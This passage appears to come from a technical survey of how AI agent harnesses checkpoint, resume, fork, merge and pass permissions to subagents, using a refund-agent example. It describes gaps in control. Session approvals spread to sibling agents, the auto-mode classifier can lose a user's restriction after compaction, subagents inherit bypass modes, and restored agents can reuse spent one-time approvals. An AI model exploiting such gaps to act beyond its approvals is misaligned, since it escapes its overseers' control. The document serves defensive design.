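| Messages, tool calls and results | Reloaded, with a summary in place of any compacted part |
| A tool call that was still running | Not rerun |
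| A background subagent, command or workflow | A note that it didn't finish |
| Scheduled tasks that belong to the session | Restored unless they have expired |
| An active goal | Restored, but its turn count, timer and token count start again |
| Standard settings files | Read again from disk, including any changes |
| Tool servers, plugins and extra folders that the user set at launch | Missing unless the user sets them again |

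The permission mode, which controls when the agent has to ask before acting, depends on how the user resumes.

Claude reads the notes about unfinished background work along with the user's next prompt. The notes don't trigger Claude Code to start working again. If a test suite was running when the machine crashed, it doesn't run again until the developer or Claude reruns it.

The rule about tool servers could affect the refund if the developer originally used a `--mcp-config` flag to connect A to the payment provider. If the developer resumes A without the flag, A's history will still include its calls to the provider, but A won't be able to query the provider to check whether the refund went through.

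LangGraph, by contrast, keeps the results of steps that finished before the checkpoint and reruns the later ones. This repeats their model calls and requests to outside services, which LangChain warns may return different results. If A were a LangGraph agent and had crashed partway through the step that sends the refund, resuming could rerun the whole step. In Claude Code, the refund call wouldn't rerun by itself, but A would have to work out whether it had succeeded. A log entry containing only "resumed" could describe either behaviour.

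### Restoring the environment

After several hours of work, an agent's useful state may include servers it has started, shell variables it has set or data it has loaded into a running program, as well as its transcript and files. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, built StateFork to give agents one set of commands for building an environment, running programs in it, taking a snapshot and restoring that snapshot. The same agent code can use different backends, including Docker containers, virtual machines, CRIU and DAPLab's own backend, Waypoint.

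The same restore command can therefore bring back different things depending on the backend. Docker restores the files but loses running programs and shell variables. Waypoint restores files, processes and the terminal session. It combines CRIU with a layered file system that stores only changes (DAPLab, *Waypoint*, 2026). A record that a StateFork agent restored snapshot 12 needs to name the backend too, or a reader can't tell whether a server started before the snapshot was running after the restore.

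DAPLab compared backends on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, using the same search method with each. Running an agent 20 times from scratch and keeping the best attempt solved under 30 per cent of the tasks in more than two hours. Waypoint reached that level in less than ten minutes and then passed it. Docker did about as well as the repeated runs. Podman, another container tool, did worse even though CRIU also saved its processes. DAPLab attributes this to slow checkpoints and the missing terminal state. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports preliminary times for Waypoint under its former name, Checkpoint-lite. Saving only the files took 66 milliseconds regardless of their size. With 1 GB of memory and files, a checkpoint took 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for Podman with CRIU.

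Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, made restores much faster by using fork. Each time the agent finishes an action and is waiting for the model's reply, DeltaBox does the following:

1. The agent's process forks, and the child stays frozen as a template.
2. CRIU saves the template to disk in the background.
3. The file system makes the current layer of changes read-only and puts an empty layer on top for new ones.

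To restore the checkpoint, DeltaBox kills the current process, switches back to the old file layers and forks the template. If it has discarded the template to free memory, it uses CRIU's copy.

Because fork copies only the calling thread, DeltaBox relies on CRIU alone if other threads or child processes are alive at the checkpoint. It also keeps network connections to the model in a separate process, because a forked copy of a half-finished exchange wouldn't work.

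The team replayed recorded searches for fixes to real software bugs. Each search had about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. Average times were:

| Method | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox, from a template | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| DeltaBox, from CRIU's copy | Same checkpoint | 9.29 ms |
| CRIU and a copy of the files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| E2B (virtual machine) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
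| A copy of the files, then rerunning every command | 313 ms | 14.2 s |

DeltaBox saves checkpoints while the model is generating its reply, so checkpointing doesn't noticeably delay the agent. Saving and restoring took 39 to 51 per cent of total time on the other systems and 1 to 2 per cent on DeltaBox.

DeltaBox's fast restore forks from an old copy of the process, so the restored process probably has a new PID, whereas CRIU restores the original one. DeltaBox can also skip full checkpoints after commands that only read files. In one test, 77 per cent of checkpoints came after such commands. To restore a skipped point, DeltaBox loads the nearest earlier full checkpoint and reruns the commands between the two. This option is off by default. When it is on, the lineage record should name both the checkpoint the agent requested and the one DeltaBox loaded.

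Systems also differ in what the agent knows after a restore. DeltaBox resumes the process from the instruction after the checkpoint, and nothing in the process's memory shows that a rollback happened. Planarian restores files, processes and some remote data but doesn't roll back the agent's message history. It then adds a notice of the rollback, a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts, so the agent can avoid a fix that has already failed. In a Mario game, an agent that used Planarian to retry from saved states scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't go back, though the comparison doesn't show how much the notice contributed.

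### How often a restore goes wrong

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, ran 347 command-line, database and household-simulation tasks on five systems. For each run they restored a random checkpoint and compared what followed with the original. They counted only differences that could affect the task's outcome. The table shows the percentage of runs with each problem:

| System | What a checkpoint covers | Needed state missing or from another time | Saved parts disagree with each other | Different result when rerun |
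|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The framework's own state | 86 | 0 | 66 |
| CrewAI | The framework's own state | 95 | 0 | 80 |
| Hermes | Project files and the last conversation turn | 73 | 69 | 63 |
| Cline | Project files, task history or both | 82 | 72 | 79 |
| E2B | Files and memory of a whole sandbox | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The systems create checkpoints at different moments, so the figures can't be used to rank them, but they show that saving more state solves only some of the problems. E2B restored everything inside the sandbox correctly, but half of its runs still diverged afterwards because the model's random sampling affects restored agents as well as forked ones.

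Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, lets the user restore the files without the task history, or the history without the files. If the user restores only the files, the agent's history can still include a passing test run even though the files are from before the fix. Claude Code's separate rewind options allow the same mismatch.

### Repeating an action after a restore

A second attempt that differs from the first is useful when the agent is looking for a better patch, but it is a problem when the first attempt had an external effect, such as A's refund, because returning A to an earlier state does not undo it.

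Choosing when to record the refund doesn't solve this by itself. If the harness records the refund after sending it, a crash between the two steps leaves a refund with no record, and A may send it again. If the harness records it first, a crash leaves a record of a refund that never happened, and A may skip it. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, causing a failure between the two steps each time. Recording afterwards went wrong in 90 workflows, and recording beforehand went wrong in 93.

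Ordinary software handles this by resending the same request with the same reference number, like the ones B adds to the shop's charges. But a restored agent may rewrite the request with a new reference number, and the provider will then treat it as a new payment. Setting the model's temperature (its degree of randomness) to zero doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output.

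*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that checks for repeated reference numbers. The bank processed the transfer twice in all ten trials where the agent returned to a checkpoint from before the transfer, but in none of the ten trials without a restore. In two further trials, the agent reused a one-time approval that had reappeared in its restored state. A service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it both times, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected it. These small tests of one model in a simulated setting show that the failure can happen easily, but not how often it happens in practice.

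ACRFence is their proposed remedy. It would keep a log of every tool call that can't be undone, with the call's arguments and the thread and branch that made it. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log:

- If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, such as the same amount to the same person with a new reference number, ACRFence returns the logged response and doesn't make the call. Zheng and colleagues call this a replay.
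- If the purpose is different, such as a payment to someone else, ACRFence blocks the call and shows the agent the log entry. The agent can continue only as an explicit fork with a new branch identifier.
- If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence tells the agent before it makes the call.

"Replay" here means nearly the opposite of what it means in LangGraph, where replaying runs the calls again. A log that contains the word is therefore ambiguous unless it also records which system wrote it.

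The rule makes sense because people often restore a checkpoint to do something different, which a strict ban on changed requests would prevent. But Zheng and colleagues haven't built ACRFence yet, and the model that compares the calls could make mistakes. It is also hard to judge whether two requests have the same purpose. If the shop owes one customer two refunds of the same amount, A should send two nearly identical requests. If the checker mistook the second for a repeat of the first, the customer would get only half the money.

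The refund would probably be safer if the harness chose the reference number and saved it before A sent the request. After a crash, the harness could send the same request again and let the provider check whether it is a repeat. This works only while the provider stores the number, which is one day in the example. A retry after an hour would be fine, but one after three days could produce a second refund. A still has the guide's seven-day figure in its history and might think three days was safe.

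Planarian tries to undo external effects instead. It sends the agent's database requests through a proxy, which saves the old values before each change. To roll back, it reverses the changes, starting with the most recent, and it blocks in advance any request that it couldn't reverse. The method assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. It also needs rules for each service, and so far Guo and colleagues have written them only for databases. Some actions, such as sending a message that someone has already read, can't really be reversed.

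### What a record of resumption needs

A useful record must identify the checkpoint and what it covered. "Restored to message 60" doesn't show whether the system also restored the files and running programs, or whether a summary had replaced earlier messages, as can happen with a fork point. If the system restored only part of this state, the record should also identify where the rest came from.

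The record also has to identify the new run separately from the session. A's session identifier covers both the instance that sent the refund and the one the developer started an hour later. The two may have different tools, settings and permissions, so an investigator needs to know which one acted. The record needs both times as well. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in saved agent state whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them, and the most common was "now". If A noted before the crash that the provider was "currently" slow, the second instance could assume it still was.

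The third requirement is a list of external effects that happened after the checkpoint, including any whose outcome is unknown. This list must be kept outside the state that the system restores, because restoring the checkpoint would otherwise erase it. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime that keeps its records of external effects when it restores a checkpoint.

For A, the record might contain:

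```
session:        A
new run:        A-2, continues A-1
started by:     developer, one hour after A-1 stopped
checkpoint:     end of saved transcript (summary + later messages)
not restored:   files, background commands, launch flags
effects since:  refund to customer 17, reference R-41, outcome unknown
```

Planarian's checkpoint records already contain much of this. Each record has its own ID, the previous checkpoint's ID, a branch, a time, a description and the results of earlier attempts. It also stores a position in the log of remote calls, and every call after that position is an effect that a rollback must handle. Guo and colleagues' example entry has no field for who started each attempt or with what settings.

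A parent–child edge doesn't fit here, because A would have to be its own parent. Linking A-2 to A-1 avoids this, but the link must still identify the checkpoint. If the developer is unhappy with A-2 and starts A-3 from the same checkpoint, A-3 comes after A-2 in time but has none of A-2's history. If A-2 has already sent a second refund, A-3 can find out only from the list of effects.

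## Committing one branch and merging several

In the payment-service example, B and C each write a fix for the double charges, and A has to decide whether to keep one and discard the other or combine the two. Unix offers little help with either choice, because no standard call reverses fork by putting a child's memory back into its parent.

### What a Unix child leaves behind

When a Unix process ends, its parent can collect its exit status by calling wait. According to the Linux manual's *wait(2)*, the call stores one integer, which the parent can use to check whether the child ended normally and with what status. The status is only the lowest eight bits of the number the child gave, according to Arch Linux, so a child that exits with 256 appears to have exited with 0, the usual code for success. The dead child remains as a "zombie" until the parent calls wait. Waiting lets the system release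 what the child still holds, according to the Linux Programmer's Manual's *WAIT(2)*.

A subagent returns its final message when it finishes, as a process returns its exit status, but the message is text that is added to the parent's history. Neither the exit status nor the message contains the child's file changes, which are already on disk. The parent therefore receives the subagent's files and message separately, and can accept one without the other. It might discard the subagent's patch and still rely on something in the message.

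### Branch contexts

Wang and Zheng's *Fork, Explore, Commit* is about the file changes. The operating-system feature it proposes, a branch context, is a private view of the files, together with a group of processes that work in it. The parent creates several at once, and each later commits its changes or aborts. Four rules apply:

- The parent's files are read-only while branches exist, so a branch's starting point can't change underneath it.
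- No branch can see or change another branch's files.
- The first branch to commit wins. Its changes go into the parent, and the system invalidates the other branches.
- A branch can create branches of its own, which commit only to their immediate parent.

The first rule differs greatly from fork, which lets both parent and child continue. If A followed this rule, it couldn't edit the payment code until B and C had finished, but its edits could never conflict with theirs.

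The third rule avoids merging. Once B has committed, C's changes are based on outdated files, and applying them could damage B's fix. But the first branch to finish may not have the best fix. *BranchContext*, a Python library from the same project, recommends racing the branches when any patch that passes the tests will do. Another of its patterns waits for all the branches, scores them and commits the best.

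A branch can therefore lose because it failed, scored lower or was slower. If a record shows only that the harness discarded C, an investigator might conclude that C's fix didn't work, when the fix had passed every test a second after B committed.

### BranchFS step by step

BranchFS provides the file half of a branch context. It uses FUSE, a Linux interface for file systems that run as ordinary programs, so it needs no administrator rights. Suppose B changes `charge.py` and deletes `retry.py`. In the design that Wang and Zheng describe, BranchFS does the following:

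1. It creates an empty folder, called a delta layer, for B's changes.
2. When B first writes to `charge.py`, it copies the whole file into B's layer. B uses that copy from then on.
3. When B deletes `retry.py`, it puts a marker called a tombstone in B's layer. Otherwise the original would reappear the next time B looked for it.
4. When B reads a file, it searches B's layer, then the layers of any ancestor branches, then the original folder. It stops at the first copy or tombstone.
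5. When B commits, it applies the deletions to the parent, copies the changed files across and raises the parent's version counter. The new count invalidates C.

If B aborts instead, BranchFS deletes B's layer, and C can continue.

Wang and Zheng measured these operations on a machine with a six-core laptop processor, taking the median of ten trials:

| | With 1 kB of changes | With 100 kB | With 1 MB |
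|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 0.32 ms | 0.51 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Abort | 0.32 ms | 0.37 ms | 0.89 ms |

The time a commit takes depends on how much the branch changed. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held a hundred files or ten thousand, because BranchFS copies nothing at that point. These times are all much shorter than a model call, which takes between 0.1 and 10 seconds. BranchFS reads files at 1,655 MB/s, compared with 8,800 MB/s on the native file system, although an optional mode for unmodified files reaches 7,236 MB/s.

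In an example in the software's documentation, Multikernel's *BranchFS* page, one agent commits and a second agent's branch is "unaffected", whereas the paper's rule would invalidate it. A "committed" log entry therefore doesn't establish that the other branches were invalidated. If the second agent can also commit, its version of a file would apparently replace the first agent's. The page also says that each branch now takes a snapshot of its parent's files when it starts. An earlier copy, Multikernel's *BranchFS* (2026), has the same example but advertised constant-time creation. The newer page doesn't mention this, so the paper's creation times may no longer apply.

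### The branch() call

BranchFS can't reliably stop the processes that a losing branch started. A program could put each branch's processes into a control group, a Linux feature for managing processes together, and kill the group later. But starting a process and moving it into the group are separate steps, and any child the process forks between them stays outside the group and isn't killed with it.

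Wang and Zheng therefore propose a Linux system call, branch(), that does all the steps at once. It has three operations: create, commit and abort. The create operation can start several children, and it returns 0 in the parent and a branch number in each child, the reverse of fork. Like clone, it takes flags:

| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| BR_FS (required) | Each child gets its own branch of the files |
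| BR_MEMORY | Each child also gets a copy-on-write branch of the parent's memory |
| BR_ISOLATE | The children can't send each other signals or debug each other |
| BR_CLOSE_FDS | The kernel closes the files that the children inherited |

When a child commits, the kernel first checks that no sibling has already done so. It then applies the child's changes and kills the siblings. The child can also replace its parent and take over the parent's PID, which Wang and Zheng compare to exec. Suppose process 400 creates branches 501 and 502, and 501 commits:

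| Moment | Running processes |
|---|---|
| Before | 400 |
| While the branches work | 400 (waiting), 501, 502 |
| After 501 commits | 400, which continues from where 501 was |

This joins fork and exec in one event. Process 501 began as a child of 400, and now PID 400 refers to what used to be 501. A parent–child record would show that 400 started 501 and that 501 ended, but not how 400 came to have 501's state. If B replaced A like this, A's identifier would belong to an instance with B's history, and whether "A" had tested the patch would depend on whether "A" meant the instance before or after the replacement. The record needs a second link, from B to the later A.

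The paper describes branch() as an unbuilt design. Wang and Zheng have since built a prototype and presented it at Open Source Summit 2026. According to their slides, also titled *Fork, Explore, Commit*, it consists of three patches to Linux 6.17 and runs in a virtual machine, where creating a branch takes 61 to 70 microseconds and committing takes 12 to 25. The prototype can create, commit and abort branches and kill their siblings. The kernel accepts the BR_ISOLATE flag but doesn't yet act on it, and memory branches and nested branches are unfinished. The list of working features doesn't include taking over the parent's PID. Wang and Zheng had not yet submitted the patches to the Linux developers.

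*TClone* (2026), which copies whole desktop environments for agents that use a screen and mouse, can similarly replace the memory of one process with that of the winning agent's process.

### What a commit can't cover

BranchFS isolates only files. If B sends a refund and then aborts, the customer keeps the money. Wang and Zheng suggest holding external actions until the branch commits, but they haven't built this. *TClone* doesn't undo emails or payments either. It suggests restricting a branch's network access, delaying its external actions or asking for approval. Delaying an action works only when the agent can continue without a reply. B could queue an email to a customer, but it couldn't test how the provider responds to a repeated reference number without sending the request.

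A database is a harder case because part of its state is in the program that uses it. *Agentic Data Environments* gives the example of a Python program with an open database connection, where a correct branch has to include both the program and the database. If the system branches only the program, both copies write to the same database and one branch's trial changes leak into the other. If it branches only the database, the program keeps outdated information about it in memory. Guo and colleagues point out that isolation is possible for a remote service only if the service supports branches.

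### Several predecessors

The shop may want both fixes, because B's reference numbers let the provider recognise a repeated charge and C's database check stops the shop from sending one. First-commit-wins would discard one fix. Wang and Zheng list merging as future work, first for changes to different files and then for changes that conflict.

When Git merges two lines of work, it records both as parents of the new commit, as in a merge commit from the ExtFUSE (2020) project. Yilmaz and Dittrich argue that Git's graph of commits and a database's nested transactions are conceptually the same. They want database researchers to rethink how they reconcile conflicting changes, partly so that databases abort fewer transactions. Like aborting a transaction, first-commit-wins discards finished work that a merge might have kept.

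Agent frameworks also merge messages. In *WorkflowOps* (2026), a workflow is a graph in which one agent's output becomes another's input. Where several branches meet, the framework joins their messages into one input, with a labelled section for each source, and pools the files they produced. The workflow engine, not any of the preceding agents, starts the next one. A parent–child edge could record only the engine or one predecessor, so it would omit most of what the agent received.

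If A merges the work of B and C into its own, the difficulty is slightly different. A started both of them, so a record with a single entry for A would have an edge from A to B and another from B to A. Splitting A's entry at the merge removes the loop:

| From | To | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| A before the merge | B | Fork |
| A before the merge | C | Fork |
| A before the merge | A after the merge | Continues |
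| B | A after the merge | Merge: patch and final message |
| C | A after the merge | Merge: final message only |

The last two rows differ because the developer might take only B's patch. C's report would still be in A's history, along with any mistake it repeats from the provider's guide. If C were recorded as discarded, an investigator looking for the source of a seven-day figure in A's later work could miss C's report. The record therefore has to include what each merge edge brought in.

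The fork point can also change before a merge. In *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a small database for agents that run in a web browser, an agent can merge a branch, drop it or rebase it. Rebasing moves the branch's starting point to the latest version of the main data, so a fork point recorded when the branch began would be wrong. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a framework that uses "forks" for branches that may diverge permanently and "frames" for short-lived branches that rejoin. An agent can start in a frame and fork only what is worth keeping.

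### The laptop purchase

Even if the files merge cleanly, the merged agent may repeat or contradict something a branch has already done outside the harness. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, give an algorithm for detecting this before the merge happens. (Yusheng Zheng also co-wrote *Fork, Explore, Commit* and the ACRFence proposal.) They call the four operations in their title execution edits. Their main example is an agent that buys one laptop for a school:

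1. The agent reserves the budget and saves a checkpoint.
2. The school approves one purchase.
3. The agent chooses supplier R, and the runtime (the trusted part of the harness) authorises the payment.
4. The agent restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L, then asks to merge L's branch into its current work.

The restored workspace contains neither the approval nor the payment. A runtime that relied on the workspace could ask the school to approve the purchase again, or pay both suppliers. It can't rely on the agent's report either, because the agent may leave out what it did earlier. The runtime therefore keeps an execution record that the agent can't change. This record contains the workflow and its checkpoints, the results the task still requires, earlier authorisations, the progress of each call and the current rules.

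The record also distinguishes calls from actions. A call is a place in the workflow where the agent can use a tool, and an action is what the call would do in the world. The payment calls for L and R refer to different actions, but the two shipping calls refer to the same one because the school will receive only one laptop. The runtime authorises each action at most once. If a restored branch reaches the approval call again, the runtime links the call to the existing approval instead of asking the school again.

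Past versions of the workflow stay in the record as a graph without loops, whose edges carry the type of edit. There are six forms of fork, restore and merge:

| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| ForkChoice | Creates two branches, of which only one can go ahead |
| ForkParallel | Creates two branches that both go ahead |
| RestoreReplace | Replaces the current branch with a copy of the checkpoint |
| RestoreLive | Runs a copy of the checkpoint alongside the current branch |
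| MergeSelect | Keeps one branch of a choice |
| MergeJoin | Keeps both parallel branches, and later steps wait for both |

B and C would be a ForkChoice if the developer wanted one fix and a ForkParallel if the developer wanted both. In a ForkChoice, the first recorded tool call in one branch disables the other. This happens earlier than in BranchFS, where every branch can work until one commits.

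### What the checker does

An edit must not lose a result that the task still requires. In the laptop example, the school wants both suppliers to stay available until the agent picks one. An edit that removed R would leave only permitted calls, but it would be unsafe unless the school had signed the removal or the R purchase had already finished.

The checker lists every order of calls that completes a required result and obeys the policy. It then removes any order that could, partway through, leave another result still open in the workflow but impossible to finish safely. Removing one order can make another unsafe, so the checker repeats this step until it finds no more orders to remove.

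Zheng and colleagues give a short example in which two safe plans can't coexist. A normal software release needs approval and then deployment. An emergency release needs deployment and then a report. The workflow itself allows these steps in any order, but the policy allows only those two sequences:

| Round | Order removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deploy, report | After deployment, the workflow still allows a normal release, but the policy forbids approving it late |
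| 2 | Approve, deploy | Nothing is left that could complete an emergency release |

No order remains, so the checker rejects the edit. This may seem too strict, since a person could decide at the start which kind of release it was. Adding a first step that declares an emergency would probably fix this, because the normal release would no longer be open when deployment began.

The checker returns one of three answers:

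- "Invalid" means that the edit doesn't fit the record, for instance because it names a checkpoint that doesn't exist.
- "Reject" means that no safe way to make the edit exists. It comes with the list of removals as a proof that another program can check.
- "Accepted" comes with the largest safe set of call orders, so the runtime doesn't block anything unnecessarily.

Before applying an accepted edit, the runtime checks that the record hasn't changed in the meantime. It then switches to the new rules in one step. Even a call that reuses an old approval moves its branch forward, which makes the earlier answer stale.

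In tests with 2 to 128 possible results, checking an accepted edit took 0.11 to 53 milliseconds. The checking time can grow very quickly when many calls can run in any order. Six such calls can run in 720 different orders, and listing that many took about 50 milliseconds.

Zheng and colleagues verified the core of this in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The Lean proofs show that the checker accepts an edit exactly when it can be made safely, that it derives all six forms correctly, and that any finite sequence of later calls and edits preserves the safety conditions. They also cover a tool call that arrives while the rules are changing. The extension to partially ordered calls, the proof that the runtime behaves like an ideal machine, and the theorem about what the record must contain are in the written appendix and were not checked in Lean.

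### What the record must contain

That theorem, Theorem 4, divides the record into four parts: the workflow with its required results, the links that show which calls refer to the same action, the earlier authorisations and progress, and the version of the rules in force. Zheng and colleagues prove that the full record is enough for an exact answer, but a record missing any whole part is not. For each part, they construct two records that are identical once that part is removed but need different answers.

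The pair for the second part is the least obvious. Suppose the policy allows one purchase approval, and the agent wants to restore a saved branch containing call y and run it alongside a branch containing call x. With purchase numbers in place of the original symbols, the two records are:

| | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | x and y | x and y |
| Known actions | Approve purchase 42, approve purchase 43 | The same |
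| Authorisations so far | None | None |
| x refers to | Purchase 42 | Purchase 42 |
| y refers to | Purchase 42 | Purchase 43 |
| Approvals needed | One | Two |
| Correct answer | Accepted | Reject |

The records contain the same calls, actions and authorisations, and differ only in the link from y. Another pair of records shows the same for links between authorisations and actions. A restored call for purchase 42 can reuse the school's existing approval if that approval was for purchase 42. If it was for purchase 43, the call needs a second approval, which the policy forbids.

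The links in these pairs connect calls and authorisations to actions, but don't record which agent came from which. So the theorem doesn't prove that a parent–child edge is inadequate, or that a lineage record needs a particular set of edge types. It also concerns the loss of a whole part of the record, so it doesn't show that every field in each part is necessary.

The pair of records for the first part is closer to lineage. The two records differ only in whether a fork created alternatives or parallel branches. A request to keep one branch is valid for alternatives but invalid for parallel branches. A system that decides merges this way would need at least one extra field on a fork edge to record this difference, which an ordinary parent–child edge doesn't have.

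The links to actions would help distinguish the two equal refunds that ACRFence might confuse. The execution record links each request to a particular refund, so the checker doesn't have to guess. But the runtime still has to assign that link correctly when it registers the call. If the two requests are identical and contain nothing that identifies their refunds, the same ambiguity arises at registration.

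### What the runtime has to control

These guarantees depend on every tool call passing through the trusted runtime. A coding agent with an ordinary shell could send a payment request from a script, and the runtime might record only that the agent ran a command. The runtime also records when it authorised a request, but the outside service must confirm that the request completed. The service must also either tolerate repeated requests or be able to report what happened to the first one.

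The workflow must also have a finite set of tool calls, which the runtime registers before it checks an edit. The runtime rejects a workflow with a loop that could call a tool any number of times. This restriction suits a purchase with an approval, a payment and a shipment better than an agent that keeps trying things until the tests pass. The policy authority can sign additions later, but somebody still has to foresee each kind of call.

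Finally, the model leaves out the agent's reasoning and everything it has read. The checker could correctly accept a merge of B's work because it would not repeat any payment, even though B's patch assumed that the provider keeps reference numbers for seven days.

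## Which permissions and approvals pass to the new agent

In the payment-service example, the histories copied to B and C include the developer's conditional agreement to a refund, but either agent could send the refund only if the harness gave it the necessary permissions. Unix also keeps a process's authority separate from its memory, and each operation passes that authority on by a different rule.

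### Credentials and open files on Unix

A forked child has its parent's user and group IDs, so it can open the same files. Exec can raise a process's authority. If a program file has its set-user-ID bit on, the kernel changes the process's effective user ID to that of the file's owner. The `passwd` command depends on this, because ordinary users need to change their own passwords but shouldn't be able to edit the password file directly. Suppose user 1000 runs it from a shell (user 0 is root, the administrator):

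| Moment | Real user ID | Effective user ID | Saved user ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shell, and its child after fork | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| The child after exec starts `passwd` | 1000 | 0 | 0 |

According to Linux man-pages, a set-user-ID-root program can switch its effective ID back and forth between the real and saved IDs, so it can use root's authority only when it needs it. A parent–child edge from the shell to `passwd` would correctly show which process started the other, but not that the child has more authority than its parent, or that this authority came from the administrator who set the set-user-ID bit.

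Linux can also attach narrower privileges, called file capabilities, to a program file, such as permission to use low-numbered network ports. A process can prevent exec from granting privileges in either way by setting its no_new_privs flag, which its children inherit. The flag remains set after exec and can't be cleared. `passwd` would then still start, but without gaining root's authority.

A forked process inherits its parent's open files and the access that comes with them. The kernel checks permissions when a process opens a file, not at each write. A server can therefore open a protected log as root, switch to an ordinary user and fork a worker. The worker can write to the log through its copy of the descriptor, although it couldn't open the file itself. If the administrator later tightens the file's permissions, both processes can still write to it.

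### Permission modes in Claude Code

Claude Code has six permission modes. In Manual mode, Claude asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. The `acceptEdits` mode lets it edit files in the working directory without asking, `plan` normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan, and `dontAsk` denies any action that would need a permission prompt. In `auto` mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. The `bypassPermissions` mode skips nearly every check.

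A subagent has the main conversation's mode unless its definition sets another. According to Anthropic, the main conversation's mode then determines whether that setting has any effect:

| Main conversation's mode | Effect of a different mode in the subagent's definition |
|---|---|
| `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` or `auto` | None |
| `plan` | The subagent stays in plan mode, unless it is a teammate |
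| Manual or `dontAsk` | The subagent uses its own mode, unless that is `bypassPermissions` or an unavailable `auto` |

The last row resembles set-user-ID. If the main conversation is in Manual mode, a subagent whose definition sets `acceptEdits` can edit files without asking, which its parent can't do. Claude Code ignores this setting in definitions that come with plugins.

In the first row, by contrast, D would run in `auto` whenever the main conversation did, even if the developer had defined D in `plan` mode to stop it editing anything. Leaving the editing tools out of D's definition would more reliably prevent edits, provided that D had no shell either. Anthropic warns that subagents may behave in less constrained ways than the main agent, and that inheriting `bypassPermissions` gives them full access to the system.

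*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) holds that each delegation in a well-formed system keeps or narrows authority. A subagent with `acceptEdits` under a Manual parent breaks this rule if its authority comes from the parent, but not if it comes from the developer who wrote the subagent's definition. A lineage record should therefore name the source of each permission.

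An ordinary subagent loses several of its parent's tools, including the one for asking the user a question, while a fork keeps the exact set and so can reuse the prompt cache. The Agent Client Protocol proposal advises against setting new tool servers on a fork because the copied history was built with the old ones.

A fork can have a tool without permission to use it, and its calls still go through the permission checks. The limits around its tools may also differ from the parent's. In Moltis, a forked session inherits the messages and the model but not the sandbox settings, so a command that succeeded in the copied history might fail in the fork, or the reverse.

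### Approvals that reach other agents

When a background subagent needs permission, Claude Code shows the prompt in the main session and names the subagent. The developer can approve that one call or choose a longer-lasting answer, such as one for the rest of the session. A longer-lasting answer applies to the whole session, including the main conversation.

Suppose B and C are forked subagents in A's session, and B asks to run a script that sends test charges to the payment provider. If the developer allows the script for the session, A and C can run it too. The permission has passed from a child to its parent and sibling, which never happens between forked processes. Threads are a closer model because POSIX requires all the threads in a process to share credentials, and on Linux the thread library applies a credential change in one thread to all the others. A record explaining why C could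 run the script without asking would need to include the session-wide approval and the fact that B's request led to it.

A copied session may keep or lose these approvals, so two copies with identical histories can have different permissions. Anthropic's *Manage sessions* explains that `/branch` keeps the approvals because the same Claude Code process continues, while `--fork-session` starts a new process without them.

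In `auto` mode, a user can clear a block with a message in the conversation that names the specific action, and this permission normally covers the action only once. The classifier also enforces restrictions that the user states, such as waiting for a review before deploying, and Claude can't lift them by judging for itself that a condition has been met. So A couldn't decide for itself that the fix was ready and the refund could go ahead.

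However, Anthropic says that Claude Code doesn't store these restrictions as rules. The classifier rereads the transcript at each check, so a restriction can be lost when compaction removes the message that contained it. In the example, the summary could omit the developer's condition, leaving both A and the classifier without it. A deny rule in the settings would still apply.

Messages between agents never count as approval. If A told B that the developer had agreed to a refund, B would still need permission from the developer or the permission system.

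### The permission mode after resuming

The mode of a resumed session depends on how the user resumes it:

| How the user resumes | Permission mode |
|---|---|
| `claude --continue`, or `claude --resume` with an ID or unique name | The mode the session ended in, with some exceptions |
| Choosing the session from a list at launch | The mode of a new session |
| `/resume` inside another session | The other session's current mode |
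| A non-interactive run with `-p` | The mode of a new non-interactive run |
| Opening a background session that is still running | The mode it is already in |

A session that ended in `plan` mode usually returns to it, whichever method the user chooses. The exceptions in the first row include `bypassPermissions`, which Claude Code doesn't restore just because the session ended in it, and `auto`, which it restores only if the account still qualifies.

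Suppose A was in Manual mode when the machine crashed, and the developer has not set a default mode. If the developer resumes A by its ID, A returns to Manual mode and has to ask before it retries the refund. If the developer picks the same session from the list, A normally starts in `auto`, the built-in default for terminal sessions, and the classifier reviews the refund. The session ID and history are the same in both cases, so the record also needs to include the mode of each run.

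### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* builds its whole design on the difference between what an agent can request and what it may do. It runs each agent as a process with explicit spawn, fork, exec and resume operations. A process's state has fourteen parts:

| Purpose | Parts |
|---|---|
| Identity and lifecycle | Identifier, image, status, child processes |
| Working state | Memory, working directory, message queue |
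| What the agent can request | Tools, loaded skills, tools the agent has written |
| What limits its actions | Capabilities, task manifest, budgets |
| Where its data came from | Sensitivity labels and sources |

An image corresponds to a program file and contains the default prompt, tools and skills. A capability here is a record that specifies a resource, the rights over it, and whether to allow, ask or deny. It can have an expiry date or a limited number of uses. The manifest sets the upper limit on permissions for the current task. The host, the application running Agent libOS, can write the manifest.

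An action goes ahead only if every one of these conditions is true:

```
the process is live
AND a capability covers the request
AND the request is within the task manifest
AND policy or a person approves it
AND the budget has room for it
AND it goes through one of the runtime's checked operations
```

A person's approval can't make up for a missing capability. Loading a skill or writing a new tool lets the agent request more actions, but doesn't increase its authority over existing resources.

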